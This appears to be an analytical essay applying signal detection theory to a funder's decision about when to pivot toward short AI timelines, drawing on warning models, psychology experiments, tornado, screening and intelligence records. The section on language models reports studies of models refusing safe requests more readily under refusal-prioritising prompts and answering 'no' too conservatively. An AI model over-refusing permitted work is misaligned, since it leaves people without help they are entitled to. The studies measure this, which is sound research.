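With quarterly observations, halving the false-alarm rate from 12% to 6% would delay the alarm by half a year, and lowering it to about 0.5% would add another year and a quarter. By their approximation for low false-alarm rates, each tenfold reduction adds about ln(10) / (d′²/2 + 0.01) observations. This is between 4 and 5 when d′ is 1, and about 42, or ten years of quarterly observations, when d′ is 0.3. When the evidence is nearly worthless, the best policy is to ignore it and raise the alarm on a date chosen from the prior alone.

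CuSum is useful for someone who has no such prior. The observer chooses a tolerable average time between false alarms, and CuSum then gives the shortest worst-case delay in detecting a change. A funder could use it without a base rate for short timelines, but would still have to specify what the evidence looks like before and after the change.

However, average delay may be the wrong thing to minimise. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that the usual criteria may not suit cases where an alarm outside a certain window counts as a miss. A pivot is such a case, because noticing the change two months late may do no harm if the work can still finish in time, but noticing it two years late may be as bad as never noticing.

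### Blum and Paté-Cornell's warning model

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) includes this kind of window in a model of when an intelligence analyst should alert a commander. The analyst cannot see the true state of the crisis, such as how far an enemy's plans have progressed, and must rely on noisy signals from sources that may be unreliable.

In each period, the analyst uses the latest signal to update the probabilities of the hidden states, then uses the probabilities of moving between states to calculate how likely the crisis is to strike in each future period. These transition probabilities depend on the adversary's intentions and capabilities, which are also uncertain.

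The last step is to compare the costs of alerting at different times. An alert has a fixed cost, however near the crisis is. The response takes time to prepare, called the lead time, and if the crisis strikes before the response is ready, there is also a cost of failure. Future costs count for less than present ones, which favors alerting later. If alerting now has the lowest cost, the analyst does so. Otherwise, the analyst waits for the next signal and repeats the calculation.

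Blum and Paté-Cornell illustrated the model with the days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. The hidden state was the position of Japan's aircraft carriers on a map of the Pacific divided into triangles, and it could change every twelve hours. The carriers had six possible targets and orders to proceed either at once or after a delay. American analysts placed them in home waters on 26 November and then heard nothing more from them.

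The model treats this silence as evidence. If at least one listening station was working, Blum and Paté-Cornell put the probability of silence in a given period at 80% for carriers in home waters or on the open ocean out of range of a target, 50% near a target, and 20% near China or the Japanese-held islands of the central Pacific, where radio traffic was normal. Each silent period therefore made a long ocean crossing somewhat more likely relative to a move through busier waters. Naval intelligence at the time took the silence to mean that the carriers were still in port.

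Blum and Paté-Cornell estimated from wartime documents that American planners should have given Manila Bay in the Philippines an 86% chance of being the target and Oahu about 10%. They set the loss from an unexpected strike on Oahu at 1 and the loss from an alert there at 0.00001. The lead time for Oahu was two days, and they discounted losses by 1.5% for each day of delay because the commanders wanted time for reinforcements to arrive.

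With these inputs, the model produced an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack. As late as 6 December, it put the chance of an attack on Oahu within the next week at only 2.5%. The alert came early because the model counted a missed attack as 100,000 times as bad as an alert.

This is weak evidence that the method would have worked in 1941, because Blum and Paté-Cornell chose the inputs knowing what had happened. They say the historical record does not document the costs or lead times. Near the values they chose, the result was more sensitive to the cost of failure than to the cost of an alert or the lead time. The alert would have come later if they had assumed that the carriers were more likely to pause on the way, or that silence on the open ocean was less likely. The decision also required about 14,000 probability judgements, though simple rules generated most of them.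 The model cannot detect a wrong prior, and it can produce alerts only for crises that someone has already imagined.

The example is more useful for its treatment of time. In the model, a commander decides whether the chance of a strike within the lead time is high enough to justify an alert now. A commander who considered only which target was most likely would have prepared Manila and neglected Oahu. A funder can apply the model's test to AI, although false alarms there do far more harm relative to misses than they do in this example.

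### Premature alarms and false ones

Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that the crisis comes eventually. "No alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature", they write. An early alert burdens the commander sooner than necessary, but it still protects against the strike when it comes.

Many people who work on AI safety likewise expect advanced AI eventually and disagree mainly about when it will arrive. On that view, a pivot in 2027 for a capability that arrives in 2034 is premature. It may still have some value if the monitoring methods carry over to the models of 2034, or if the funder has trained people who can adapt them.

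But quick work on today's AI models goes out of date, unlike an alert in the detection model. If the monitoring tools are useful for five years after they are ready, a pivot that starts in January 2027 covers arrivals from 2030 to 2034. It does little about an arrival in 2040, in which case it is as wasteful for the funder as a false alarm. The harm of acting early therefore grows with the size of the error, up to the full harm of a false alarm. A payoff matrix with one figure for all false alarms overstates the harm of those that are slightly early and may understate the harm of those that are much too early.

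A funder also doesn't need to assume that the crisis must come. If the capability might never arrive, some alarms are false. The funder can allow for this by giving each year a probability of arrival and letting the probabilities add up to less than 100%.

### A timing rule

Given yearly chances of arrival, the funder can compare pivoting now with pivoting in a year. Let c be the loss from being pivoted for one year, mainly the slow research that the funder gives up. Let C be the extra loss if the capability arrives before the pivot has taken effect. If the lead time is L years, starting the pivot now covers arrivals from L years onwards, and starting a year later covers only those from L + 1 years onwards.

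Waiting a year therefore saves c but exposes the funder to arrivals between L and L + 1 years from now. If h is the chance of an arrival in that one year, the expected cost of the exposure is h × C, and the funder should pivot now when

h × C > c, which is the same as h > c / C.

If being caught unprepared is 20 times as bad as being pivoted for a year, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Only arrivals during the year after the lead time count towards it. The funder is too late for earlier arrivals either way, and would be ready for later ones whether it pivoted now or a year from now.

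In January 2027, the year that matters to a funder with a three-year lead time is 2030. Suppose the funder puts the chance of arrival at 1% in 2027, 2% in 2028, 4% in 2029, 6% in 2030 and 7% in 2031, which add up to its 20% prior on short timelines, and expects the yearly chance to stay near 7% for some time after that. The table shows when it should start, depending on its lead time.

| Lead time | Arrivals exposed by waiting until January 2028 | Chance | When to pivot |
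|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Those in 2028 | 2% | January 2029 |
| 2 years | Those in 2029 | 4% | January 2028 |
| 3 years | Those in 2030 | 6% | January 2027 |

Each extra year of lead time moves the pivot a year earlier. If the funder learns of new capabilities months after the laboratories reach them, that delay has the same effect as a longer lead time.

A higher chance of very early arrival does not strengthen the case for a slow pivot. Another forecaster might also put short timelines at 20%, but spread over the same five years as 5%, 5%, 4%, 3% and 3%. This forecaster expects AI sooner, yet with a three-year lead time the chance that matters is only 3%. The funder should not pivot to three-year work, and would do better to look for work that takes effect within months. The single-look rule cannot distinguish the two forecasts because it uses only the total probability of short timelines.

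The 5% bar applies to a single year, so it is not comparable with p*. A pivot that ran from 2027 through 2031 and proved to be a false alarm would cost 5c. Being caught costs 20c, so k would be about 4 and p* about 20%. A funder that applied the 5% bar to its total probability of short timelines would pivot much too readily.

The rule compares only this year with next year, so it can mislead if the chance of arrival rises above the bar and then drops. If 2030 were unusually dangerous and later years were safe, the funder might pay for a pivot long after it had stopped being useful. In that case, the funder should also compare pivoting now with never pivoting. The rule also treats the pivot as a single step, though a funder can pivot in parts, each with its own cost and lead time.

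### The value of waiting for information

Besides saving a year's cost, waiting can save the funder from a mistake if next year's evidence shows that the pivot was unnecessary. This matters when the pivot is hard to undo. A funder that could reopen its doctoral programmes at no cost could pivot now and reverse the decision when the evidence came in, but this isn't possible if the researchers have left for good.

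Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed a similar choice about land. Developing a wilderness is irreversible, while preserving it for now leaves both options open. If people may learn more about what the wilderness is worth, the case for postponing development is stronger than a comparison of average costs and benefits suggests. Economists call the difference quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

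In the timing rule, this value is a second saving from waiting. Let r be the chance that evidence in the coming year would persuade the funder not to pivot after all. Let S be what it would then save, on balance, by not being locked in. The expected saving is r × S, and the bar rises to

h > (c + r × S) / C.

If C is still 20c, r is 25% and S is 2c, the bar is 1.5 ÷ 20, or 7.5%. The funder facing a 6% chance of arrival in 2030 should then wait, although it should have pivoted at once if no new evidence were expected. If r is 5%, the bar is 5.5% and the funder should still pivot.

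The argument for waiting therefore depends on what evidence the funder expects. News that wouldn't change its decision doesn't raise the evidence threshold for acting now. A funder that says it is waiting for more information should be able to name a result that might appear within the year and would make it drop the pivot.

In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) distinguishes the value of learning, given that one waits, from the net value of waiting when one can learn. In the timing rule, the value of learning is r × S. The net value of waiting is c + r × S − h × C, which can be negative even when the funder would learn a lot.

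Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. This assumption partly holds for AI timelines, since laboratories will publish new models whatever the funder does. But some information may come only from pivoting. Researchers who work closely with current models might notice changes in the pace of progress that the theorists they replaced would have missed. In that case pivoting also produces information, and the bar should rise by less, or even fall.

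Waiting can also be irreversible. After the last useful starting date for 2030, no new spending can protect the funder against an arrival that year. The rule already includes this loss as h × C, so a funder that raises its threshold because the pivot is irreversible should not lower it again to account for the lost year.

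## Experiments on where people set their criterion

Experimenters choose the base rate, the payoffs and the sensitivity, so they can calculate the best criterion and measure how far people depart from it. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1960s. On average, people move their criterion in the right direction when the payoffs or the base rate change, but not far enough.

### Payoffs and the pull of accuracy

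In one version of the task, eight paid volunteers saw a dot on a screen and had to say which of two equally common, overlapping categories it came from. A right answer earned three cents for one category and one cent for the other, and a wrong answer earned nothing. To earn the most, a volunteer had to choose the one-cent category only when the dot's position was at least three times as probable under that category as under the other, which is a β* of 3. Each session had 480 dots with feedback and then 120 without.

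People given this kind of task usually settle on a criterion between 3, which earns the most, and 1, which gives the most right answers, even when they are told to maximise their earnings. With a d′ of 1, the most profitable criterion is right only 61% of the time and the most accurate one 69%, so anyone who dislikes being wrong will be reluctant to go all the way to 3. The experimenters tested this explanation by paying both categories equally and making one three times as common. The best criterion was again 3, but it now maximised accuracy as well as earnings, and the volunteers came closer to it.

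Dislike of error is probably only part of the explanation. Expected earnings change very little near the best criterion, so people who learn from their earnings have little reason to keep adjusting it. Earnings change even less there when d′ is 1 than when it is 2.16, and the volunteers did worse with the lower value. People may also misjudge the payoffs or probabilities. If three cents feels only twice as good as one, the criterion that maximizes the felt reward is 2.

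Feedback can change how much people favor accuracy over payoff. Ordinary feedback tells people what the right answer would have earned, so every error looks like a loss. In a later experiment, some volunteers instead learned what the best policy would have earned on the same trial, which was sometimes nothing. They set better criteria than those who got ordinary feedback, especially when d′ was low. A board gives ordinary feedback when it reviews a failed pivot by asking what the funder would have done with hindsight. It could instead ask what the best rule would have recommended on the evidence available at the time.

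### Adjustable alarms

The experimenters inferred the dot volunteers' criteria from their answers. A funder that writes down a trigger for pivoting chooses its criterion explicitly, which is closer to setting an alarm. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues asked 72 engineering students to set the threshold of an alarm that flagged faulty products. Either 15% or 85% of the products were faulty. In some batches the students lost 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, and in others the penalties were reversed. The students saw these figures on the screen, learned after each product whether they had been right, and could reset the alarm after every ten products.

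When the larger penalty moved from misses to false alarms, participants should have raised the likelihood ratio they required almost sixfold. They raised it by a factor of about 1.6, roughly a quarter of the correct change on a logarithmic scale, and did not get closer with experience.

If the funder uses its prior correctly but responds to its k of 5 as weakly as the students did, it will act as though k were about 1.5 and wait until the probability of short timelines reaches 40% instead of 17%. With a prior of 20% and a d′ of 1, it will pivot in only 32% of worlds with short timelines, compared with 77% under the best rule. Its expected cost will be 0.74 instead of 0.55, not much better than the 0.80 from always pivoting.

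One group of students could also see, for each setting they considered, how likely a product was to be faulty if the alarm sounded and if it didn't. This group responded almost correctly to the base rate and lost fewer points than students without the display (an average of 8.7 per product, against 11.8). But they responded no better to the payoffs, and their settings best fitted a rule that maximises accuracy and ignores payoffs. Telling a funder how often a given trigger would be right may therefore help it use its prior, but its threshold could still be wrong because it hasn't properly accounted for the payoffs.

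Botzer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on adjustable alarms by Lehto and colleagues (1998). About 30% of the adjustments went in the wrong direction, yet the participants did nearly as well as people whose alarm set the best threshold automatically. A flat earnings curve could explain this, because a wrong adjustment near the peak reduces earnings only slightly. In the funder's case, the same curve doesn't protect against an error as large as the students'.

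### Rare targets

Short timelines may be improbable, and people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues have studied this low-prevalence effect in visual search, where it matters for jobs such as reading medical scans. Raising the criterion is partly the right response to a rare target, but not when misses do enough harm to offset the low base rate.

The effect has held up with new materials. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large group of online volunteers judged images of skin lesions, and those who got feedback became more reluctant to report disease when it was rare. This reluctance carried over into the next block of images, after the prevalence had changed. *You shall not pass* found a similar shift among people checking faces against IDs, who missed more fakes when fakes were rare, often with relatively high confidence.

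Without feedback, the skin-lesion study found no such effect, and the results leaned slightly the other way. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous blood cells, cites other experiments in which rarity clearly made people readier to say yes. Feedback seems to determine whether rarity makes people more or less ready to say yes. People who learn the answer each time discover that targets are rare, while people who never learn it may start to count weaker and weaker cases as targets.

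A funder waits years to learn whether it was right, which puts it closer to the second group. But it may treat each year without advanced AI as feedback that short timelines are rare, and so require stronger evidence before acting. These experiments don't show which tendency would prevail. They do suggest that the funder should specify in advance what evidence would make it act, so that it can notice later if it has begun to accept weaker evidence.

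Experimenters can also shift the criterion deliberately. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, Wolfe and colleagues inserted short bursts of common targets with feedback into long stretches of rare ones, and people remained more willing to report a target afterward. Another team got a similar result by falsely telling people that they had missed targets. A strategy team that rehearses many scenarios with short timelines could lower its criterion in the same way without learning anything about when AI will arrive.

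### Sensitivity and criterion in language models

Language models already help people weigh evidence about timelines, as they did for the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues. If a team asks a model whether the evidence justifies a pivot, the answer will depend on the model's criterion as well as its sensitivity.

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity and criterion separately in 44 open models, using questions such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scored how much each action would help. Larger models within a family were generally more sensitive, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of one 24-billion-parameter model had criteria on opposite sides of neutral. Of the 21 models whose criterion could be estimated well, 18 were conservative, meaning they said yes less often than the rule warranted. For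 some of them, reversing the question showed that this was mainly a preference for the word "no".

Dong and colleagues trained four models on the outputs of copies whose internal activity they had altered. This moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. Accuracy rose by one to five percentage points because all four models had started out too conservative. On outside tests where a model was already too ready to act, the same training usually left accuracy the same or worse. A model's criterion on the household questions also barely predicted its criterion on three of four other tests, so a team can't assume that a model's caution on one task applies to timelines.

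Instructions also shift the criterion. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests under different standing instructions. All 13 refused more readily when told to prioritise refusal than when told to prioritise answering, but their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones changed much less. The result is less certain for the three leading commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. Telling a model to "be careful about short timelines" may likewise change how often it recommends a pivot without making it better at judging the evidence.

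In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) varied sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, in three small models over 168,000 trials. Changing the temperature moved the criterion, but it also changed how well the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, partly because it changed the answers themselves.

Models also use base rates differently from people. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% came from an AI. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16. Before the training that turns them into assistants, the models multiplied their odds by between 1.2 and 4. After it, five of the six multiplied them by at least 39. One model's shift in log-odds was about half as large when the prompt named the human share first.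 Laubrock notes that the trained models give more extreme odds in general, and the overreaction looks smaller when measured against the spread of their own answers.

### Models that receive the costs

A team could also state the penalties for errors and let the model work out the threshold, but small models often fail at this. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of small open models to answer a question only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. Adding a line that allowed the reply "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should increase abstention. Even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was correct, the models barely compared it with the threshold.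 *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly reports that models kept answering as the penalty for errors rose.

More capable language models set their thresholds more accurately. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models to make decisions about kidney-disease screening, a game of hidden roles and the results of social science experiments. They told the models that a miss was 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which implies thresholds from 33% down to 5%. They also posed the same choices as bets and as explicit probability thresholds. Of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the correct thresholds, and its thresholds changed little with the form of the question. The two weaker models often required a higher probability when the choice was a bet.

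Training can fix much of the problem in small language models. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, studied six such models on cases from 20 fields, including finance and medicine. When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Mentioning the payoffs also shifted the stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation, although the evidence was the same. A person who thinks short timelines are more probable because they would be terrible makes the same mistake and will count the harm of a miss twice.

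Yamin and colleagues trained each model to keep its original probability and choose the action with the lower expected loss. Both errors fell. The improvement in decisions carried over almost fully to new fields, but less well to new ways of describing the payoffs. When the descriptions were of an entirely unfamiliar kind, models trained to answer directly still chose wrongly 16% to 43% of the time.

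When answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing from the prompt, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to at least 85%. This skill may matter more to a funder than the arithmetic, because the costs of a pivot are seldom written down, and any threshold a model gives without them relies on an assumed cost ratio.

It is safer to ask the model for a probability and apply the threshold separately. For the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study, one stated probability was over 90% as useful for predicting the model's other answers as all of its remaining responses together. But a consistent probability can still be wrong. Moon used questions with known answers to correct models' confidence, then applied the threshold separately. At a threshold of 50%, this beat the models' own decisions when the correction came from the same set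 of questions. When the correction came from a different set of trivia questions, the method did worse at a threshold of 75% than offering "I abstain" as an option. For AI timelines, nobody has a set of resolved cases on which to base the correction.

### From the laboratory to a strategy team

The weak response to costs is the finding most likely to carry over to funders. Participants responded weakly even though the experimenters told them the exact costs, which a funder has to estimate. Participants in the dot task also set worse criteria when sensitivity was low, and timeline evidence may well have low sensitivity. Both problems push a funder with a k above 1 towards pivoting too late. If k is below 1, the same pull towards accuracy would make the funder pivot too readily.

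The size of the error is much harder to transfer to timeline decisions. The dot-watchers had hundreds of chances to learn from their results in each session, and Botzer's students had 160 products after a practice batch. A funder making a timeline pivot gets one decision and may wait years for the result. But the students took only 10 to 17 seconds on average to choose a setting, for a prize of at most about $7, while a strategy team can spend weeks on the question, calculate p* and argue about it. None of these experiments tested whether such deliberation removes the bias.

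A team can test whether costs influence its threshold enough without waiting to see when AI arrives. Its members choose a threshold for a k of 5 and later, with no reminder of the formula, choose one for a k of 2.5. The first should be about 17% and the second about 29%. If the two answers are nearly the same, the costs are having too little influence on the decision.

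## Warning systems with long records of hits and false alarms

Outside the laboratory, professionals who issue warnings also set a criterion where misses and false alarms do unequal harm, and some have decades of results. Tornado forecasters and doctors who run screening programmes have the most cases. Officials who order hurricane evacuations have fewer, but they face the same timing problem as the funder. Intelligence analysts often can't tell, even afterwards, whether they were right.

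### Tornado warnings

Forecasters at the US National Weather Service watch storms on radar and get a lot of practice deciding whether to warn people in a storm's path. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, count about 1,400 tornadoes a year between 2008 and 2022, and Graham (2026) reports 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025.

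The US National Weather Service aims to detect at least 72% of tornadoes, give at least 13 minutes' notice on average, and keep false alarms to at most 71% of its warnings. Bewley and colleagues found that it had consistently missed the detection and lead-time goals since 2011, but had met the false-alarm goal in nine of twelve years. *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, a dataset from the service's parent agency, NOAA, lists detection rates of 57%, 58% and 61% for three of the years when the goal was 72%. Bewley and colleagues' figures imply an average lead time of about eight minutes since 2017, counting each unwarned minute of a tornado as zero minutes' notice.

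The false-alarm ratio in these goals is the share of warnings that no tornado follows, whereas the false-alarm rate in signal detection theory is the share of harmless storms that set off a warning. Calculating the rate requires knowing how many harmless storms the forecasters considered, and the official records don't include that number. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, therefore assume that tornadoes make up 10% of the cases. They call this value arbitrary, though earlier work suggests that the true value is probably between 5% and 20%.

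Estimates of d′ for tornado warnings depend heavily on the assumed base rate of tornadoes, which still has to be guessed after three decades of warnings. Suppose forecasters give advance warning of 70 tornadoes out of 100, and three-quarters of their warnings are false alarms, roughly as in 2011. That means 210 false alarms. If tornadoes are 10% of the cases, there were 900 harmless storms, so the false-alarm rate is 23% and d′ is about 1.25. With a base rate of 5%, d′ would be about 1.75, and with 20% it would be about 0.5.

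The hit rate also depends on what counts as a hit. Until October 2007, the service counted a warning as a hit even if it came after the tornado had touched down. Brooks and Correia point out that a system that spotted every tornado just after it formed would then have had a perfect detection rate without giving anyone advance notice. They count only warnings issued before touchdown. Under the looser definition, a funder's three-year pivot would also count as a hit if it began one year before the capability arrived.

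By the stricter count, the share of tornadoes with advance warning rose from 26% in 1986 to 70% in 2011, then fell to 50% in 2016. The average notice given for those tornadoes also fell, from 18.8 minutes before 2012 to 15.6 minutes afterwards. The false-alarm ratio fell too, as it would if forecasters had raised their criterion, and Brooks and Correia conclude that sensitivity stayed about the same. They link the change to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one that struck Joplin, Missouri. In 2005, by contrast, NOAA had cited surveys in which emergency managers and the media found more false alarms "tolerable" in return for longer lead times and better detection.

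Other explanations are possible. The default length of a warning dropped from 45 minutes to 30, which would reduce both detection and advance notice. In *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings*, Gerard (2026), a former NOAA meteorologist who watched this happen, blames the service's poor results on lost priority and dwindling training. But a loss of skill would not normally make false alarms rarer. It should also have affected severe thunderstorm warnings, and Brooks and Correia found that those barely changed in 2012. A higher criterion explains the sudden drop better, but Brooks and Correia's data end in 2016, so Gerard may be right about later years.

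Brooks and Correia know of no study that estimates the costs of the two errors, but we can work out what cost ratio, k, would justify the forecasters' behaviour. With a 10% base rate and the 2011 figures above, k is about 8. With a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm ratio of 70%, which is close to the later record, it is about 5. The threshold probability for issuing a warning would have risen from 11% to 17%. Base rates of 5% and 20% give different values of k, but it falls in both cases. The warning record doesn't show whether 8 or 5 was the better ratio.

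NOAA told Bewley and colleagues that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, and that half of the deadly ones kill one person, so any measure based on deaths relies on very few events. Bewley and colleagues also found that the weather service has no data on how the public responds to its messages, which makes it hard to say how many lives a hit saves.

The average detection rate is also a poor measure of how well the worst storms are detected, because weak tornadoes are much more common. For many years after 2000, about 90% of tornadoes rated 3 on the 0-to-5 damage scale had advance warning, compared with 60% to 70% of those rated 0 or 1.

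### False alarms and later responses

False alarms cause disruption, and if they also make people ignore later warnings, the criterion for issuing a warning should be higher. In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter tested whether they have this effect by comparing tornado casualties in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the local ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

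Survey results are less consistent. Ripberger and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who thought their local warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. But in 2019, Lim, Liu and Egnoto reported from surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states that the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether that person took protective action. Most respondents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, which may be why the actual ratio had so little influence.

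The casualty study is stronger evidence in one way, because it measures harm rather than what people say they do. However, its data don't directly show that people ignored the warnings, and places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the analysis didn't account for. False alarms seem likely to weaken people's response to warnings, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

A funder could face the same problem. If it persuades researchers to change careers for a capability that doesn't arrive by 2031, they may not listen the next time. If that risk made a false alarm 50% worse, a k of 5 would fall to 3.3 and the threshold probability would rise from 17% to 23%. The tornado studies don't show whether 50% is the right figure for the funder, since spending an hour in the basement unnecessarily is a much smaller sacrifice than changing careers unnecessarily.

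### Medical screening

Doctors can find the inputs to the rule for β* more easily. In 2000, the psychologists Swets, Dawes and Monahan recommended using the rule to set the cut-off for a diagnostic test. The base rate is how common the disease is among similar patients. Researchers can measure sensitivity by comparing the test's results with those of a more reliable examination, such as a biopsy. The cost ratio depends on how bad it is to miss the disease compared with putting a healthy person through an unnecessary procedure.

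*Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns) collects published d′ values from several fields. Cervical cancer tests have values of 1.6 to 1.8, tornado forecasts about 1.0, and the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test for prostate cancer about 2.0.

If 5% of the men who take the PSA test have a cancer that needs treatment, the odds against such a cancer are 19 to 1. If missing a cancer is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, β* is 1.9, and the best cut-off is about 1.3 standard deviations above the average score of healthy men. If it is 50 times as bad, β* is 0.38 and the cut-off falls to about 0.5. The table assumes normal curves of equal width.

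| k | Threshold probability | Cancers found | Cancers missed | Unnecessary biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 38 | 12 | 89 |
| 50 | 2% | 47 | 3 | 288 |

The lower cut-off finds nine more cancers and sends 199 more healthy men for a biopsy. Even with the higher cut-off, 70% of positive results are false alarms, about the same share as for tornado warnings.

A programme can fix one of its error rates instead of stating how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, but it then accepts a weighting of the two without examining it. Scurich and colleagues calculate that with a d′ of 1, holding one error rate to 10% leaves the other at about 60%, and holding it to 1% leaves the other at about 90%.

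Screening records are also incomplete, because doctors seldom biopsy men with low scores and so don't find some of the cancers that screening missed. Researchers can fill this gap by examining a sample of patients regardless of score, much as the weather service could record the storms its forecasters decided not to warn about.

### Hurricane evacuation

A hurricane forecast improves as the storm approaches, but a large city can take days to evacuate, so officials have to decide while the forecast is still poor. In 2008, Eva Regnier studied this trade-off with a model of storm movement based on the tracks of past Atlantic hurricanes. She used the tracks to estimate both the chance that a storm will hit a given city and how accurately anyone can predict the hit at each lead time.

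Regnier found that if officials want no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, given typical evacuation times and the uncertainty about the storm's track. If large population centres could decide 48 hours ahead instead of 72, they would save hundreds of millions of dollars a year on average, because some storms turn away during the extra day.

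Better forecasts also help. The National Hurricane Center scores its forecasts every year, and in 2025 its Atlantic track forecasts beat the 2020–2024 average at every lead time, according to CIRA (2026), a weather research institute. Even if forecasts don't improve, an official can gain by making the evacuation faster. A funder could likewise speed up its response by drafting grant agreements and finding staff before it decides to pivot. If this cut the lead time it needs from three years to two and a half, it could watch the evidence for another six months without losing any protection.

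The 10% limit is a judgement about how many needless evacuations are acceptable to save a life, and it cannot be justified by the storm tracks. Some humanitarian agencies make such judgements before the season starts. In forecast-based financing, which the Red Cross uses for floods and storms, an agency and its donors agree on a trigger, a set of actions and a sum of money that becomes available when a forecast reaches the trigger. They can test a proposed trigger on old forecasts and count how often it would have led them to act in vain. They also avoid arguing about the threshold during the few days when they could be delivering supplies.

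### Intelligence warnings

Intelligence analysts look for rare events, such as attacks and coups, and often don't find out what would have happened without their warning. If a warning leads a government to strengthen its defences and the enemy then calls off the attack, the warning looks like a false alarm.

In *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, a chapter in a National Academies volume on intelligence analysis, McClelland (2011) argues that agencies should score their warnings. Analysts would only have to attach a probability or a yes-or-no prediction to their usual work. Researchers would later compare the predictions with events and calculate d′.

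Scoring requires predictions that can turn out wrong. The US National Intelligence Estimates, formal assessments for policymakers, include a standard page with a scale of terms from "remote" to "almost certainly". McClelland searched recent unclassified estimates and found that these terms hardly appeared, while vague words such as "could" were much more common. An estimate that a country could build a weapon is compatible with any outcome, as is the statement that AI could transform the economy by 2031.

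Without scores, people judge the agencies by their most spectacular failures. McClelland notes that nobody gives analysts credit for the countries they correctly judged to have no weapons of mass destruction. Even an excellent system would look bad when judged this way, because the base rate is low. In McClelland's example, a company drug-tests 1,000 employees, 2% of whom are users. The test catches 95% of users and wrongly flags 5% of the others, so it produces 19 hits and 49 false alarms, and only 28% of the people it flags are users. Those error rates correspond to a d′ of about 3.3, higher than any value in Scurich and colleagues' list. Terrorists make up far less than 2% of airline passengers, so an equally accurate airport screening system would have an even higher share of false alarms among the people it flags.

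McClelland also suggests that people overcorrect their criterion after a famous error. After US agencies failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, they wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 1987, the crew of the USS *Stark* did not treat an approaching Iraqi jet as hostile, and its missiles killed 37 sailors. The next year, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. McClelland presents this as speculation, and two pairs of well-known disasters are weak evidence because it is easy to pick pairs that fit. But the idea is plausible, because people in experiments shift their criterion when the penalties for misses and false alarms change, and a disaster makes the harm from one of those errors much more vivid.

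The evidence that scoring improves performance comes from other fields. Dutch weather forecasters who learned after a year that their probabilities were too high became markedly more accurate the following year. In US hospitals that took part in a national system for comparing infection rates, bloodstream infections in intensive care fell by 31% to 43% during the 1990s, although these figures have no comparison group. Forecasters and hospitals get frequent, clear results, so analysts who wait years for an ambiguous answer would probably improve more slowly.

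### AI timelines on the same scale

| Field | Past events | Clarity of the outcome | Agreement on costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado warnings | About 1,400 tornadoes a year | High for tornadoes, but no count of harmless storms considered | Official goals, but no known estimate of the costs |
| Medical screening | Thousands of patients for a common test | High after a biopsy, lower for people with negative results | Partial, since doctors and patients weigh the harms differently |
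| Hurricane evacuation | Many storm tracks, but few strikes on any one city | High within days | Fair for money, poor for lives |
| Intelligence warnings | Few of any one kind | Often low | Poor, and possibly unstable after a famous error |
| AI timelines | None | High if the forecast names a capability and a date, but only after years | Poor |

Of these fields, intelligence warning is the most similar to forecasting AI timelines. A funder that names a capability and a date will eventually be able to check its forecast more clearly than many intelligence analysts can, but it has no earlier arrivals of such a capability to learn from. In the other fields, even after thousands of cases, people also disagree about how bad misses and false alarms are, or don't say. More data on AI progress is therefore unlikely to produce agreement on k.

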